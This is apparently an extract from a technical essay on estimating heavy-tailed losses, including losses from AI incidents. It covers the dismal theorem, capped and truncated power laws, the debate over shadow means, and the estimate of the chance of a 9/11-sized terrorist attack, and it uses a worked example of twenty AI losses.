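Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the objections and finds that the result depends on the prior. Weitzman derives his prior from the principle that an analyst who knows nothing should reach the same conclusions in any units of measurement, but Millner sees no good reason to apply that principle to consumption growth. Another standard rule, choosing the prior with maximum entropy, gives an exponential prior for s, which makes the predictive tail fall faster than any power law.

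Even that does not make Weitzman's expected value finite if ln C is normal. For a known s, the expected value contains the factor exp(η²s²/2), which grows faster with s than the exponential prior declines. Weitzman concedes that a prior that declines fast enough would give a finite expected value, but adds that this value would depend heavily on the prior's details.

The dependence on the prior is more severe for power-law losses. For the mean to be finite, the prior has to exclude every exponent at or below 1, not just make very low ones less probable, and it has to put little enough probability just above 1. Twenty losses cannot justify either restriction, so outside evidence has to. This objection therefore applies in full to deaths and money. It shows that the infinite mean is not a finding about AI incidents, but also that a finite mean obtained with a floor on the exponent is partly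 an assumption.

#### The value of a catastrophe

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the value Weitzman places on extreme poverty. If the harm from losing all consumption is infinite, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact. Nordhaus points out that real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when avoiding them would be prohibitively expensive. Millner considers the objection to the utility function the most robust, and shows that other standard utility functions give finite results even with heavy tails.

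This reply does little to help someone who only counts deaths or dollars. The expected number of deaths gives every death the same weight, and its predictive mean is still infinite. An analyst could make it finite by giving each additional death less weight than the one before, but few people would defend that choice. Aversion to large losses has the opposite effect. If the harm from an incident grows with the square of its size, the expected harm is infinite for any α of 2 or less, including the estimate of 1.5.

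#### What a precaution is worth

An infinite expected loss does not by itself determine what to do. As Millner reports, several economists replied to Weitzman that an infinite value for the first unit saved shows only that people should save more than a tiny amount. The best amount to save can still be finite. Millner thinks this reply assumes too much, because it requires a way to transfer consumption to the future with certainty. If spending only makes catastrophes less likely, its total value can be infinite too. In one of Millner's examples, the total is infinite when η is above 1.5.

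Part of this reply also applies to incident losses. Nordhaus observes that if no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between policies. Suppose a safeguard would cover the first $10 million of any loss and do nothing about the rest. In the twenty-loss example, it would save an average of $2.47 million per incident when uncertainty about α is included and $2.37 million under the plug-in exponent, so the uncertainty barely affects the estimate. But for a safeguard that reduces the frequency of all incidents, the calculated saving is infinite whether the reduction is 10% or 1%. The calculation therefore cannot rank the two reductions, even though the larger one is obviously better.

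#### Evidence that the tail is thinner

Nordhaus also tests whether economic disasters have a tail heavy enough for the dismal theorem to apply. Using output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and Rytgaard's estimator, he finds an exponent of 4.22 (standard error 0.16) for ten-year declines of more than about 15%, and 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. He concludes that these tails are too thin at normal levels of risk aversion, but acknowledges that overlapping observations make the standard errors too small.

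This is the right kind of evidence, but the test relies on point estimates, which leave out the uncertainty about the exponent that causes the problem. The estimate for the largest declines is the most relevant and the least certain. An analyst with 20 AI losses is less able to rule out an infinite mean, because the 95% interval for α includes values below 1.

#### Limits on the worst outcome

Some critics reply that the worst outcome has a limit. Nordhaus uses ice-core records to argue that climate sensitivity is almost certainly below about 12°C, and cites work by Christopher Costello and colleagues showing that such a bound removes the infinite value. Millner agrees that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by a given date. But consumption could still fall to zero at a temperature below that limit, which would make the value infinite again.

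Economists can also bound the damage directly. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, describes a study by Simon Dietz that assumed climate change could never destroy more than 99% of consumption. In one scenario, the average damage per tonne of carbon dioxide was $445, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $21 and $1,862. Frank regards setting the value of a lost civilization as an ethical problem as well as an economic one.

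Of the replies, this one applies most directly to deaths, because the size of the world's population is a fact rather than a value judgement, unless we count future generations. For money the limit is less clear. A company can lose no more than its assets are worth, but the harm it does to other people can exceed that, and there is no agreed price for the collapse of a society. Weitzman's warning about sensitivity to the limit still holds. In the twenty-loss example, raising the limit from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would add $2.2 million to the expected loss per incident, compared with a plug-in mean of $3 million.

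## Setting an upper limit on the loss

Putting an upper limit on the loss makes the mean finite, but the mean's value then depends on the limit and on what the analyst assumes about losses just below it.

### The capped mean

Let H be the cap, the largest loss the analyst counts, and let h = H/x_m be its size as a multiple of the threshold. A loss above H counts as a loss of exactly H. The area under the exceedance curve then stops at H, as it does when Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, price a layer of insurance. For a known exponent this gives

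capped mean = x_m × [1 + (1 − h^(1−α))/(α − 1)]

At α = 1 the fraction becomes 0/0, and the capped mean is x_m × (1 + ln h). The formula also works for exponents below 1, where the mean keeps growing with the cap. At α = 0.7, for example, raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles the mean.

To include uncertainty about α, the analyst takes the area under the predictive curve instead. With Jeffreys's prior, that gives

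adjusted capped mean = x_m × (1 + ∫ e^L (1 + L/T)^(−n) dL)

with L running from zero to ln h. This is the integral that was infinite without a cap. The table gives the results for the twenty-loss example and for a record of 100 losses with the same estimate of 1.5. All means are multiples of x_m.

| Cap, as a multiple of x_m | Plug-in mean | Adjusted mean, 20 losses | Inflation factor | Adjusted mean, 100 losses | Inflation factor |
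|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.94 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.07 | 1.04 |
| 10^6 | 3.00 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 3.21 | 1.07 |
| 10^9 | 3.00 | 24 | 7.9 | 3.23 | 1.08 |

Raising the cap a million-fold adds 2% to the plug-in mean but multiplies the adjusted mean estimated from 20 losses by more than six. With 100 losses, raising the cap hardly changes either mean.

At the highest cap, the adjusted mean from 20 losses is 24, compared with 21.7 if α were known to be exactly 1. It is higher because α could be well below 1. The posterior probability that α is below 0.7 is only 1 in 620, but those values account for more than half of the adjusted mean, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

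### Choosing a realistic cap

With the threshold at $1 million, a policy that pays at most $10 million has h = 10, and uncertainty about α raises the expected payment by only 4%. Even with a $1 billion limit, the increase is 28%. For many insurance contracts, then, uncertainty about α only modestly raises the expected payment on one claim.

However, an insurer can lose more than the limit on any one policy. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and that each new contract raises the most it can lose. If a single faulty model could trigger a thousand $10 million policies, the upper limit on the loss from that event would be $10 billion.

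A government concerned with the whole economy needs a much higher cap. If the cap is one year of world output, a little over $100 trillion, then h is about 10^8 and the adjusted mean is 13 times the threshold. But losses could exceed a year's output, because a catastrophe could also destroy wealth that took decades to build up. A cap five times as high would raise the adjusted mean to about 19 times the threshold.

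The limit on deaths is clearer. Suppose the 20 losses are death tolls from incidents that each killed at least ten people, the threshold. The limit is the world population, about eight billion, so h is 8 × 10^8. The plug-in mean is 30 deaths per incident and the adjusted mean is about 220. Around 65 of the 220 deaths come from the possibility that an incident kills everyone alive. The probability of this is about 1 in 120 million per incident under the predictive distribution and 1 in 23 trillion under the plug-in exponent.

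### Capped, truncated and bending tails

Capping moves all the probability of losses above H to H itself. This is correct for an insurer, because a $50 million loss under a $10 million policy costs the insurer $10 million. It is a stronger assumption for deaths, because it treats any death toll above eight billion from the power law as an event that kills everyone.

Truncation assumes instead that losses above H never happen, and spreads their probability over the smaller losses in proportion. The exceedance probability becomes

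P(X > x) = (x^(−α) − H^(−α))/(x_m^(−α) − H^(−α))

which falls to zero at H without any build-up there. This could suit property damage in a city, where the total value of the buildings sets the limit.

A third possibility is that the tail follows a power law for a while and then bends down. Albrecher and Beirlant call this tempering and suggest one cause in insurance: companies may examine the largest claims more closely and so pay less on them. The simplest version multiplies the power law by an exponential factor:

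P(X > x) = (x/x_m)^(−α) × exp(−(x − x_m)/θ)

The parameter θ sets where the curve bends below the power law. At a loss of θ, the exceedance probability is about 37% of the power-law value, and at 10θ it is practically zero.

The next table shows the results of all three treatments for the twenty-loss example, with H set to a billion times the threshold and the same posterior for α in each.

| Treatment of the tail | Plug-in mean | Adjusted mean | Inflation factor |
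|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at H | 3.0 | 24 | 7.9 |
| Truncated at H | 3.0 | 17 | 5.5 |
| Bending, θ = H/10 | 3.0 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Bending, θ = H/100 | 3.0 | 8 | 2.7 |

When an analyst includes uncertainty about α, the adjusted mean varies by a factor of three depending on which of these treatments is used. The choice makes little difference with a plug-in exponent of 1.5.

We cannot tell from the losses whether the power law has an upper limit. *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) shows that below the limit, the densities of a truncated and an ordinary power law differ only by a constant factor, 1 − h^(−α), where h is the limit divided by the minimum loss. At α = 1.5 and h = 1,000, that factor is within 0.003% of 1. Albrecher and Beirlant describe a formal test for truncation, but it would have little power to detect a limit this high from 20 losses, because even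 without a limit, the chance that any of them would exceed that level is about 1 in 1,600.

### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean for war deaths

Cirillo and Taleb wanted a limit without the sudden break that truncation produces. Their method stretches each recorded loss x into a new value z that has no upper limit:

z = x_m − H ln((H − x)/(H − x_m))

A loss of 1% of H grows by only about half a percent, while a loss of half of H becomes 0.69H and a loss of 99% of H becomes 4.6H. The analyst fits a heavy tail to the stretched values, then reverses the transformation and calculates the mean. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean, because it is not immediately visible in the data.

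*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* applied the method to 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, scaling the deaths to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the estimated exponent was about 0.63, so the mean would be infinite without an upper limit. The shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths per conflict, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. This ratio fell as the threshold rose, reaching 1.85 at one million deaths.

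The gap between the shadow mean and the recorded average may be somewhat smaller than the paper reports. Putting the paper's published exponent and scale into its formula gives a shadow mean of about 30 million, or 1.7 times the recorded average. The shadow mean is a plug-in estimate, so it leaves out the uncertainty about α.

Cirillo and Taleb found that raising the cap from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, and concluded that the exact cap was unimportant. That conclusion is reasonable for world population, which is known to within a few percent, but not for a cap in dollars that might be wrong by a factor of ten. At this exponent, such an error would more than double the mean.

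Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects to the transformation itself. Reversing it turns every stretched value above H into a value between 63% and 100% of H. Corral shows that the probability density therefore rises without limit as deaths approach the whole population, and calls this "unphysical" because there is no reason to expect so many events that kill nearly everyone.

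Corral's example is Cirillo and Taleb's later analysis of 72 historical epidemics, with an exponent of 0.62, a threshold of 200,000 deaths and a population of eight billion. Capping gives a mean of 29.9 million deaths, the logarithmic transformation 26.5 million and truncation 18.3 million. If the tail bends exponentially, the mean is 6.6 million when the bend is at a tenth of the population and 2.7 million when it is at a hundredth. The recorded average is 14 million. Corral also tries other transformations that leave small epidemics unchanged and allow no more deaths than there are people. Changing one parameter in these transformations varies the mean between 3.9 million and 26.5 million.

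These results contradict Taleb and Cirillo's claim that truncation gives a higher mean than their logarithmic transformation. In the twenty-loss example, with the cap at a billion times the threshold, the adjusted mean is 22 times the threshold with the transformation, 17 with truncation and 24 with capping. The transformation gives an expected loss close to that of a plain cap and puts the same heavy weight on the worst outcomes.

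### Does the tail thin out before the limit?

In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo argues that extrapolating a power law greatly overstates the risk of extinction. He is responding to Stephen Clare's estimate, which used a power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. As Clare and Rani Martin explain in *How bad could a war get?*, Braumoeller's exponent gives each war a 3-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, that implies about a 1.2% chance of an extinction-level war by 2100.

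Part of Grilo's argument is logical. Under a power law, the chance that a war with 800 million deaths goes on to reach eight billion is the same as the chance that one with eight billion goes on to reach 80 billion. The second is impossible, so the power law must fail at some upper limit. A cap or a truncated tail is enough to account for that limit. The logic does not show that the tail thins out well before the limit, so Grilo relies on data for that claim.

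Grilo took annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, as a share of world population, and fitted distributions to the deadliest tenth of those years, about 20 observations. A power law and a generalized Pareto distribution both fitted closely. The power law gave an annual extinction probability of 0.0122%, while the generalized Pareto gave exactly zero because its fitted tail ended below 100% of the population. Grilo's preferred figure, the median across 100 families of distributions, was about 6 in 100 trillion. In a later post, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo adds that the tail drops abruptly once annual conflict deaths exceed about 0.1% of the population.

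Aaron Clauset, whose methods for fitting power laws appear earlier, replied that chance has the most influence at the far end of the tail, so the curve will often seem to bend downwards at the largest few events even when the true distribution is a power law. Clauset also warned that a high R², the measure Grilo used to rank the fits, does not indicate a good fit for heavy-tailed data. Grilo's results support this warning, since the 102 fitted distributions with an R² of at least 99.7% gave annual extinction probabilities ranging from zero to 15.7%.

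Earthquake researchers face the same difficulty, even though they have far more data. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* notes that until a great earthquake happens, a catalogue can look truncated when the real limit is much higher. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) used a global catalogue whose largest earthquake had a magnitude of 9.1. At first, the record was consistent with any truncation point from 9.1 upwards. Adding data up to the end of 2017 narrowed this to 9.1–10.8. Earthquake energy increases about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so the two ends of that range still differ in energy by a factor of more than 300.

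Twenty AI losses would also be too few to detect even an early bend in the tail. Suppose the tail in the twenty-loss example bends at 100 times the threshold, or $100 million. The adjusted mean would then be 3.0 times the threshold instead of 24, and the plug-in mean would be 2.7. But if the losses came from a straight power law, the likelihood-ratio total for all 20 would favour it over the bending tail by an average of only 0.03. That is about a third of its advantage over the lognormal calculated earlier, which was already too small to detect. The same 20 losses are therefore consistent with almost no inflation and with an inflation factor of eight.

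A bend in the data can also be misleading. Albrecher and Beirlant describe German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, measured as a share of the value of the country's buildings. The 15 worst years fall below the power law, and a truncated model puts the maximum annual loss at 0.28% of that value. The model may describe those 34 years well, but nothing physical prevents a flood from destroying more than 0.28% of Germany's buildings. An insurer that used 0.28% as a cap would be assuming that the worst possible year is close to the worst on record.

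#### Reasons beyond the data

Clare and Martin conclude that theory is needed to determine whether and where the tail ends. They discuss two reasons why enormous wars might be rarer than a power law predicts: public pressure for peace may increase as more of the population becomes involved, and the largest wars may be too complicated to organise. Neither reason fully convinces them. They also think that, with biological weapons and military AI, technological limits no longer prevent a war from causing human extinction.

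Evidence from epidemics supports Grilo's objection. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) finds that a lognormal tail fits the death tolls at least as well as a power law. Some AI harms probably have natural limits too. Losses from a fraud, for example, cannot exceed what its victims own. A system that deliberately tried to kill people might be different, because the ability to kill most of the population could also allow it to kill the rest. In that case probability might build up at the limit, as it does with a cap, but we could not estimate how much from records of crashes and frauds.

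#### Combining the possibilities

In the discussion of Grilo's post, Clare accepted that the original estimate was too high and should have included models with thinner tails, but thought Grilo had overcorrected. They disagreed partly about how to combine the models, with Clare preferring some kind of mean to the median. Grilo replied that a simple mean gives outliers too much influence: 33 models with negligible extinction probabilities averaged about 1 in 10 trillion, and adding one more model raised the average to about 6 in a million.

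Grilo is right that a model should not receive a weight of 1 in 34 just because it was the 34th on a list. But a median can't replace an expected loss, which is by definition a weighted mean. If 51 models out of 100 predicted a loss of zero, the median would be zero however large the losses predicted by the other 49. Someone who distrusts a heavy-tailed model should give it less weight and explain why.

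In the twenty-loss example, the probabilities given to each tail shape matter more than the exact position of the cap. If an analyst gives a 90% probability to a tail that bends at 100 times the threshold and 10% to a power law that continues up to a cap of a billion times the threshold, the adjusted mean is 5.1 times the threshold. Reducing the power law's probability to 1% lowers the adjusted mean to 3.2 times the threshold.

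## Testing whether the adjusted figure is too high

An adjusted figure that is higher than the plug-in figure may still be closer to the truth. Shen and colleagues compare the two methods only with each other, which cannot show which is more accurate. A better test is to choose a true exponent, draw 20 losses from that power law, calculate both estimates, and check how well each describes the next loss. Repeating this many times shows whether averaging over α removes an error or adds one. The test assumes an exact power law and a known threshold, so it cannot assess the choice of tail.

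### How often a 1-in-1,000 loss happens

Suppose an analyst wants the level that the next loss has a probability p of exceeding, perhaps to set a reserve. The plug-in level solves (x/x_m)^(−α̂) = p. Since α̂ = n/T, this means

ln(x/x_m) = (T/n) × ln(1/p)

If the true exponent is α, the next loss exceeds this level with probability exp(−αT ln(1/p)/n). T varies from sample to sample, but αT always follows a gamma distribution with shape n, which is half the chi-squared variable behind the exact interval for α. For such a variable G, the average of e^(−sG) is (1 + s)^(−n). Setting s = ln(1/p)/n gives the frequency over all samples:

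(1 + ln(1/p)/n)^(−n)

This is always higher than p, and it does not depend on α.

| Stated probability | Actual frequency, 10 losses | Actual frequency, 20 losses | Actual frequency, 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| 1 in a million | 170 in a million | 27 in a million | 2.4 in a million |

Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, derive the same formula for insurers that set their capital from a short record of losses. The thin-tailed exponential distribution gives exactly the same failure frequencies, so heavy tails do not cause the extra failures. The number of unknown parameters matters more. With 20 losses from a lognormal distribution with unknown centre and spread, the estimated 1-in-1,000 level fails 0.42% of the time, rather than the intended 0.1%.

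The same calculation explains Johnston's result that the predictive distribution with a prior proportional to 1/α passes this test exactly. Its level is

ln(x/x_m) = T × (p^(−1/n) − 1)

so s is now p^(−1/n) − 1, and (1 + s)^(−n) equals p. For exceedance probabilities, then, the increase over the plug-in estimate is a correction, and it is the right size for every true α. The prior matters, though. A flat prior corrects too little, and with 20 losses its 1-in-1,000 level fails about 1.4 times in 1,000.

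Gerrard and Tsanakas also consider keeping the plug-in method but aiming for a stricter probability. With 20 losses, an analyst who wants a true frequency of 1 in 1,000 would have to aim for about 1 in 3,800, which gives the same level as the predictive distribution. They prefer the predictive distribution because a regulator would otherwise have to set a different target for every insurer.

The stated frequency is an average over many independent samples. Gerrard and Tsanakas warn that when insurers share their data, each gets a better estimate but their failures become linked. Analysts of AI losses who all rely on the same public record would have an extreme form of this problem. If the 20 losses in that record happened to be unusually small, every analyst would set the level too low.

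### Fixing the loss size instead

The result changes if the analyst starts with a loss size and estimates the probability of exceeding it. With α = 1.5, the chance of a loss above 21.5 times the threshold is 1%. *Parameter Uncertainty in Exponential Family Tail Estimation* (Landsman and Tsanakas, 2012) shows that plug-in estimates of such a probability from 20 losses average 1.28%, which is 28% too high. Averaging over bootstrap estimates, a common way to include uncertainty about α, roughly doubles the excess. The predictive distribution with the 1/α prior is even further off, averaging 1.85%.

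On average, the plug-in method overstates the probability of a given loss, yet losses exceed the levels it sets more often than it predicts. Both can be true because the estimate of α varies from sample to sample. About one sample in ten gives an estimate above 2.07, and about one in ten gives an estimate below 1.16.

| With a true α of 1.5 | Estimate of 2.07 | Estimate of 1.16 | Average of the two |
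|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a loss above 21.5 × x_m (truly 1%) | 0.17% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| True chance of exceeding the level stated as 1% | 3.6% | 0.26% | 1.9% |

When the true chance is 1%, an estimate can be at most one percentage point too low but several points too high, so overestimates dominate the first row. In the second row, the harm comes from the sample that makes the tail look thin. That sample puts the 1% level at only 9 times the threshold.

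Whether bias or random error matters more depends on what the estimate is for. Landsman and Tsanakas argue that some upward bias is desirable when an insurer sets its capital, because the insurer aims to fail no more often than promised. Bias is more of a problem in pricing. If a reinsurer sells r independent policies and prices each from its own sample, random pricing errors partly cancel. They add an amount proportional to r to the squared gap between total premiums and total losses, while a shared bias adds an amount proportional to r². Landsman and Tsanakas add that real policies are never that independent, and that a small upward bias can serve as a safety margin.

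They also offer an estimator that removes most of the bias, although it can give negative probabilities far out in the tail. The bias is small compared with the scatter. When the true probability is 1% and there are 20 losses, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the plug-in estimate is 1.24 percentage points, more than four times the bias.

### Why means behave differently

For any α above 1, the plug-in mean is too low whenever the estimated α is too high, which happens in about 53% of samples of 20 losses. If the true α is 1.5, the true mean is 3 times the threshold and the median plug-in mean is 2.9 times. Judged by the median, the method looks nearly unbiased, but the estimates vary widely. The middle 80% of samples give means from 1.9 to 7.3 times the threshold. The estimated α is 1 or less, making the plug-in mean infinite, in about 2% of samples of 20 losses and 7% of samples of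 ten.

The average of the plug-in mean over samples is therefore infinite. It is still infinite after discarding the samples with an estimate of 1 or less, for the same reason that restricting the prior to exponents above 1 did not make the adjusted mean finite. The average over samples is the wrong standard for judging an uncapped plug-in mean. The adjusted mean does no better, since it is infinite for every sample.

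A cap makes the comparison possible. The results below use a cap of 1,000 times the threshold, a true α of 1.5 and 20 losses per sample.

| Estimate of the capped mean | Average over samples, as a multiple of x_m | Error in that average | Share of samples in which it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.94 | | |
| Plug-in | 3.31 | 13% too high | 53% |
| Adjusted, prior 1/α | 4.32 | 47% too high | 32% |

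If the goal is to be right on average for a fixed exponent, the adjustment adds an error. An analyst with that goal should use a formula built for it, such as Rytgaard's. Opdyke makes a similar complaint about inflated capital estimates and lists Bayesian estimators among the methods whose estimates convexity appears to inflate.

A Bayesian would reply that an analyst with one sample does not know that α is 1.5, and that the errors of the adjusted capped mean balance out over many cases if the prior matches the distribution of exponents across those cases. But the prior 1/α cannot match any real distribution of exponents, because its weights add up to infinity.

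### The chance of a 9/11-sized attack

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used real data to produce an estimate that accounts for uncertainty about a tail. They asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier or should have been expected from the record of smaller attacks. Their database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed 9/11, which the database records as 2,749 deaths in New York. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

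The power law fitted attacks with at least ten deaths, of which there were 994, and its tail exponent was 1.4 (2.4 in their notation). To include uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, which treats the record as a stand-in for everything that could have happened:

1. Draw a new record of 13,274 attacks at random from the old one, allowing repeats.
2. Refit the tail to the new record.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more.
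4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

They did this for three families of tails, and also let the threshold vary for the power law.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
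| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Re-estimating the threshold raised the figure because the threshold was four or five deaths in 15% of the resampled records, and the average exponent in those records was about 1.2. The figure from a second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier.

Uncertainty about α had almost no effect on the main estimate, which is 32% with the single best exponent and 30% with the bootstrap. With 994 attacks, averaging over α should by itself raise the figure by only about half a percentage point, so the small drop probably comes from details such as rounding and treating deaths as whole numbers. If the exponent of 1.4 had been estimated from 20 attacks, the chance that any one attack in the tail reaches 2,749 deaths would have risen from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 760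 under the predictive distribution.

The chance of at least one attack also cannot exceed 100%, which can reverse the effect of convexity. Averaging over α raises this chance when the expected number of such attacks is below one and can lower it when the expected number is above one. Over a long period, uncertainty about α may therefore reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe even though it raises the expected number of catastrophes.

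Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012–2021 depended more on the number of attacks than on the shape of the tail. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance ranged from 19% to 46% across the three families. Under the power law alone, it ranged from 12% with 400 attacks a year to 94% with 10,000.

They also tested their method on artificial data from a known power law. When they estimated the probability of the largest value in each sample, the estimate was within a few percent of the true probability for samples of about 100 or more. When they instead planted a value with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimates could be several times too high in very small samples but became accurate with a few hundred observations. We would expect this pattern from Landsman and Tsanakas's result for fixed loss sizes.

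### What the published discussion found

*The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six responses, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested whether the 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 attacks from each of three distributions and ran Clauset and Woodard's code on them, once with the threshold fixed at ten and once with the code choosing it. The intervals contained the true chance of a 9/11-sized attack between 89% and 92% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

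The 71% came from a generalized Pareto distribution, which approaches a power law only far out in the tail. The code tended to set the threshold too low and make the tail too heavy. The 64% is harder to explain. The simulated data mixed real records below ten deaths with an exact power law above, and the threshold was fixed at ten. Cui and colleagues suggest that fixing the threshold understates the uncertainty, but ten was the true threshold in that simulation, so this cannot fully explain the result. Only about 75 of each 1,000 attacks would have been in the tail, though that is still almost four times as many as in the twenty-loss example.

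Other discussants thought the estimate itself was too high. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted generalized Pareto tails to the same attacks, again leaving out 9/11.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | Estimated ξ | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 3.1% to 18.3% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0 to 7.1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0 to 0.2% |

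Reich and Porter favour the higher thresholds and question whether the 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. But an attack as large as 9/11 did happen, which is evidence against a model that gives it at most a 0.2% chance. How strong that evidence is is debatable, because the attack also prompted the question.

Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance. The fitted power law matched the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks poorly. Clauset and Woodard's rule for choosing the threshold compares cumulative probabilities, which are so close to 1 far out in the tail that a poor fit there has little effect on the choice. Letting the exponent change at 80 deaths cut the chance to about 4%, but Mohler chose that break by eye, and the evidence for it was modest (p = 0.07). Mohler also suggests checking whether a model's other implications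 are plausible. If the exponent is 1.4, there is a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills about 37,000 people or more, which seems implausible for attacks with knives or guns.

Schoenberg (2013) pointed out that a power law with an exponential taper might make 9/11 an outlier after all. Schoenberg and Gill (2013) each doubted that the attacks were independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Gill noted that terrorism had declined in Western Europe and grown in India over the period. White (2013) used US presidents to illustrate the danger of assuming a constant rate: none was assassinated before 1865, three of ten were between then and 1901, and only one has been since. A bootstrap cannot reveal this kind of change because it resamples the same record.

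Gill also asked why Clauset and Woodard had not used Bayesian methods. With 994 attacks in the tail, a Bayesian treatment of the exponent would have made little difference. Using the predictive distribution with the 1/α prior raises the chance that a given attack in the tail reaches 2,749 deaths by only about 3%.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible models can overfit, particularly as a higher threshold leaves fewer attacks to fit. They accepted that statistics offers no clear way to reconcile tail models that disagree, or to compare fits made to samples of different sizes. They argued for giving the power law some priority because it was the only model with published mechanisms to explain the frequency of large attacks. An analyst of AI losses cannot yet make the same argument, because Perrier's mechanism is only a toy model.

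## Narrowing the uncertainty with outside evidence

Twenty losses are consistent with exponents from about 0.9 to 2.2. An analyst who wants a narrower range needs other evidence, such as longer records from other industries, tests of AI systems or expert judgement about disasters that haven't happened yet.

### A prior measured in losses

The simplest way to include outside evidence is to give α a gamma prior, with density proportional to α^(a−1) e^(−bα) and average a/b. Shevchenko and Wüthrich show that the posterior is then also a gamma distribution. After n losses whose logarithms sum to T, a becomes a + n and b becomes b + T, so the average exponent is

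(a + n)/(b + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* losses whose logarithms sum to *b*. Jeffreys's prior adds no losses, and a flat prior adds one loss exactly at the threshold.

Suppose the analyst adds a prior worth 20 losses to the twenty-loss example. If the prior is centred on α = 2, then b is 10 and the average exponent rises to 40/23.33 = 1.71, which gives a plug-in mean of 2.4 times the threshold. If it is centred on 0.7, the exponent reported for the costs of nuclear incidents, then b is 28.57 and the average falls to 0.95, which makes the plug-in mean infinite. The table uses caps because both priors leave some chance that α is 1 or less, which makes the uncapped adjusted mean infinite.

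| Prior | Average α | Chance that α is 1 or less | Adjusted mean, cap of $1 billion | Adjusted mean, cap of $1 trillion | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (no extra losses) | 1.5 | 5% | $3.8 million | $6.3 million | 1 in 4,200 |
| 20 losses, centred on 2 | 1.71 | 0.1% | $2.6 million | $2.7 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 20 losses, centred on 0.7 | 0.95 | 64% | $10.8 million | $47 million | 1 in 450 |

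The choice of comparison changes the chance of a billion-dollar loss by a factor of about 70. The cap hardly matters with the prior centred on 2, but with the prior centred on 0.7 it matters more than it did without outside evidence.

The two priors also differ in influence, even though each is worth 20 losses. The average exponent is a weighted average of n/T and a/b, and the weight on the recorded losses is T/(b + T). (One formula in Shevchenko and Wüthrich's paper inverts n/T, but a later section gives it correctly.) The recorded losses get 57% of the weight against the prior centred on 2 but only 32% against the one centred on 0.7, because losses from a heavier tail have larger logarithms, which make b larger. A prior centred on 0.7 needs to be worth only 16 losses to bring the average exponent below 1.

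Experts can supply a prior directly. In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example, an expert expects an exponent of 5 and gives a two-thirds chance that it lies between 4 and 6. The matching gamma prior carries as much information as about 23 observed losses. By the same reasoning, someone who is two-thirds sure that α is between 1.6 and 2.4 claims to have that much information. Most people have no intuition about tail exponents, so the paper also shows how to start from a range for the average loss. With a threshold of $1 million, an average loss of $2 million to $5 million corresponds to exponents from 2 down to 1.25. But asking for the average loss assumes that it is finite, so the answer can't be evidence that α is above 1.

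### Exponents from other industries

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) calls a loss distribution borrowed from a comparable process a "lookalike". The analyst may add a small chance of extreme failure, then refits the distribution as AI data arrive. Perrier tries this on an imaginary delivery business that replaces its forecasting, warehouse picking and transport with AI. In one version, the chance of a total cost above 30 units falls from 17% to 5%, while the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 50 to 63. Perrier assumed the heavier tails, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real AI systems. The method also relies on goodness-of-fit tests to detect a poorly matched lookalike, and 20 losses are too few for that.

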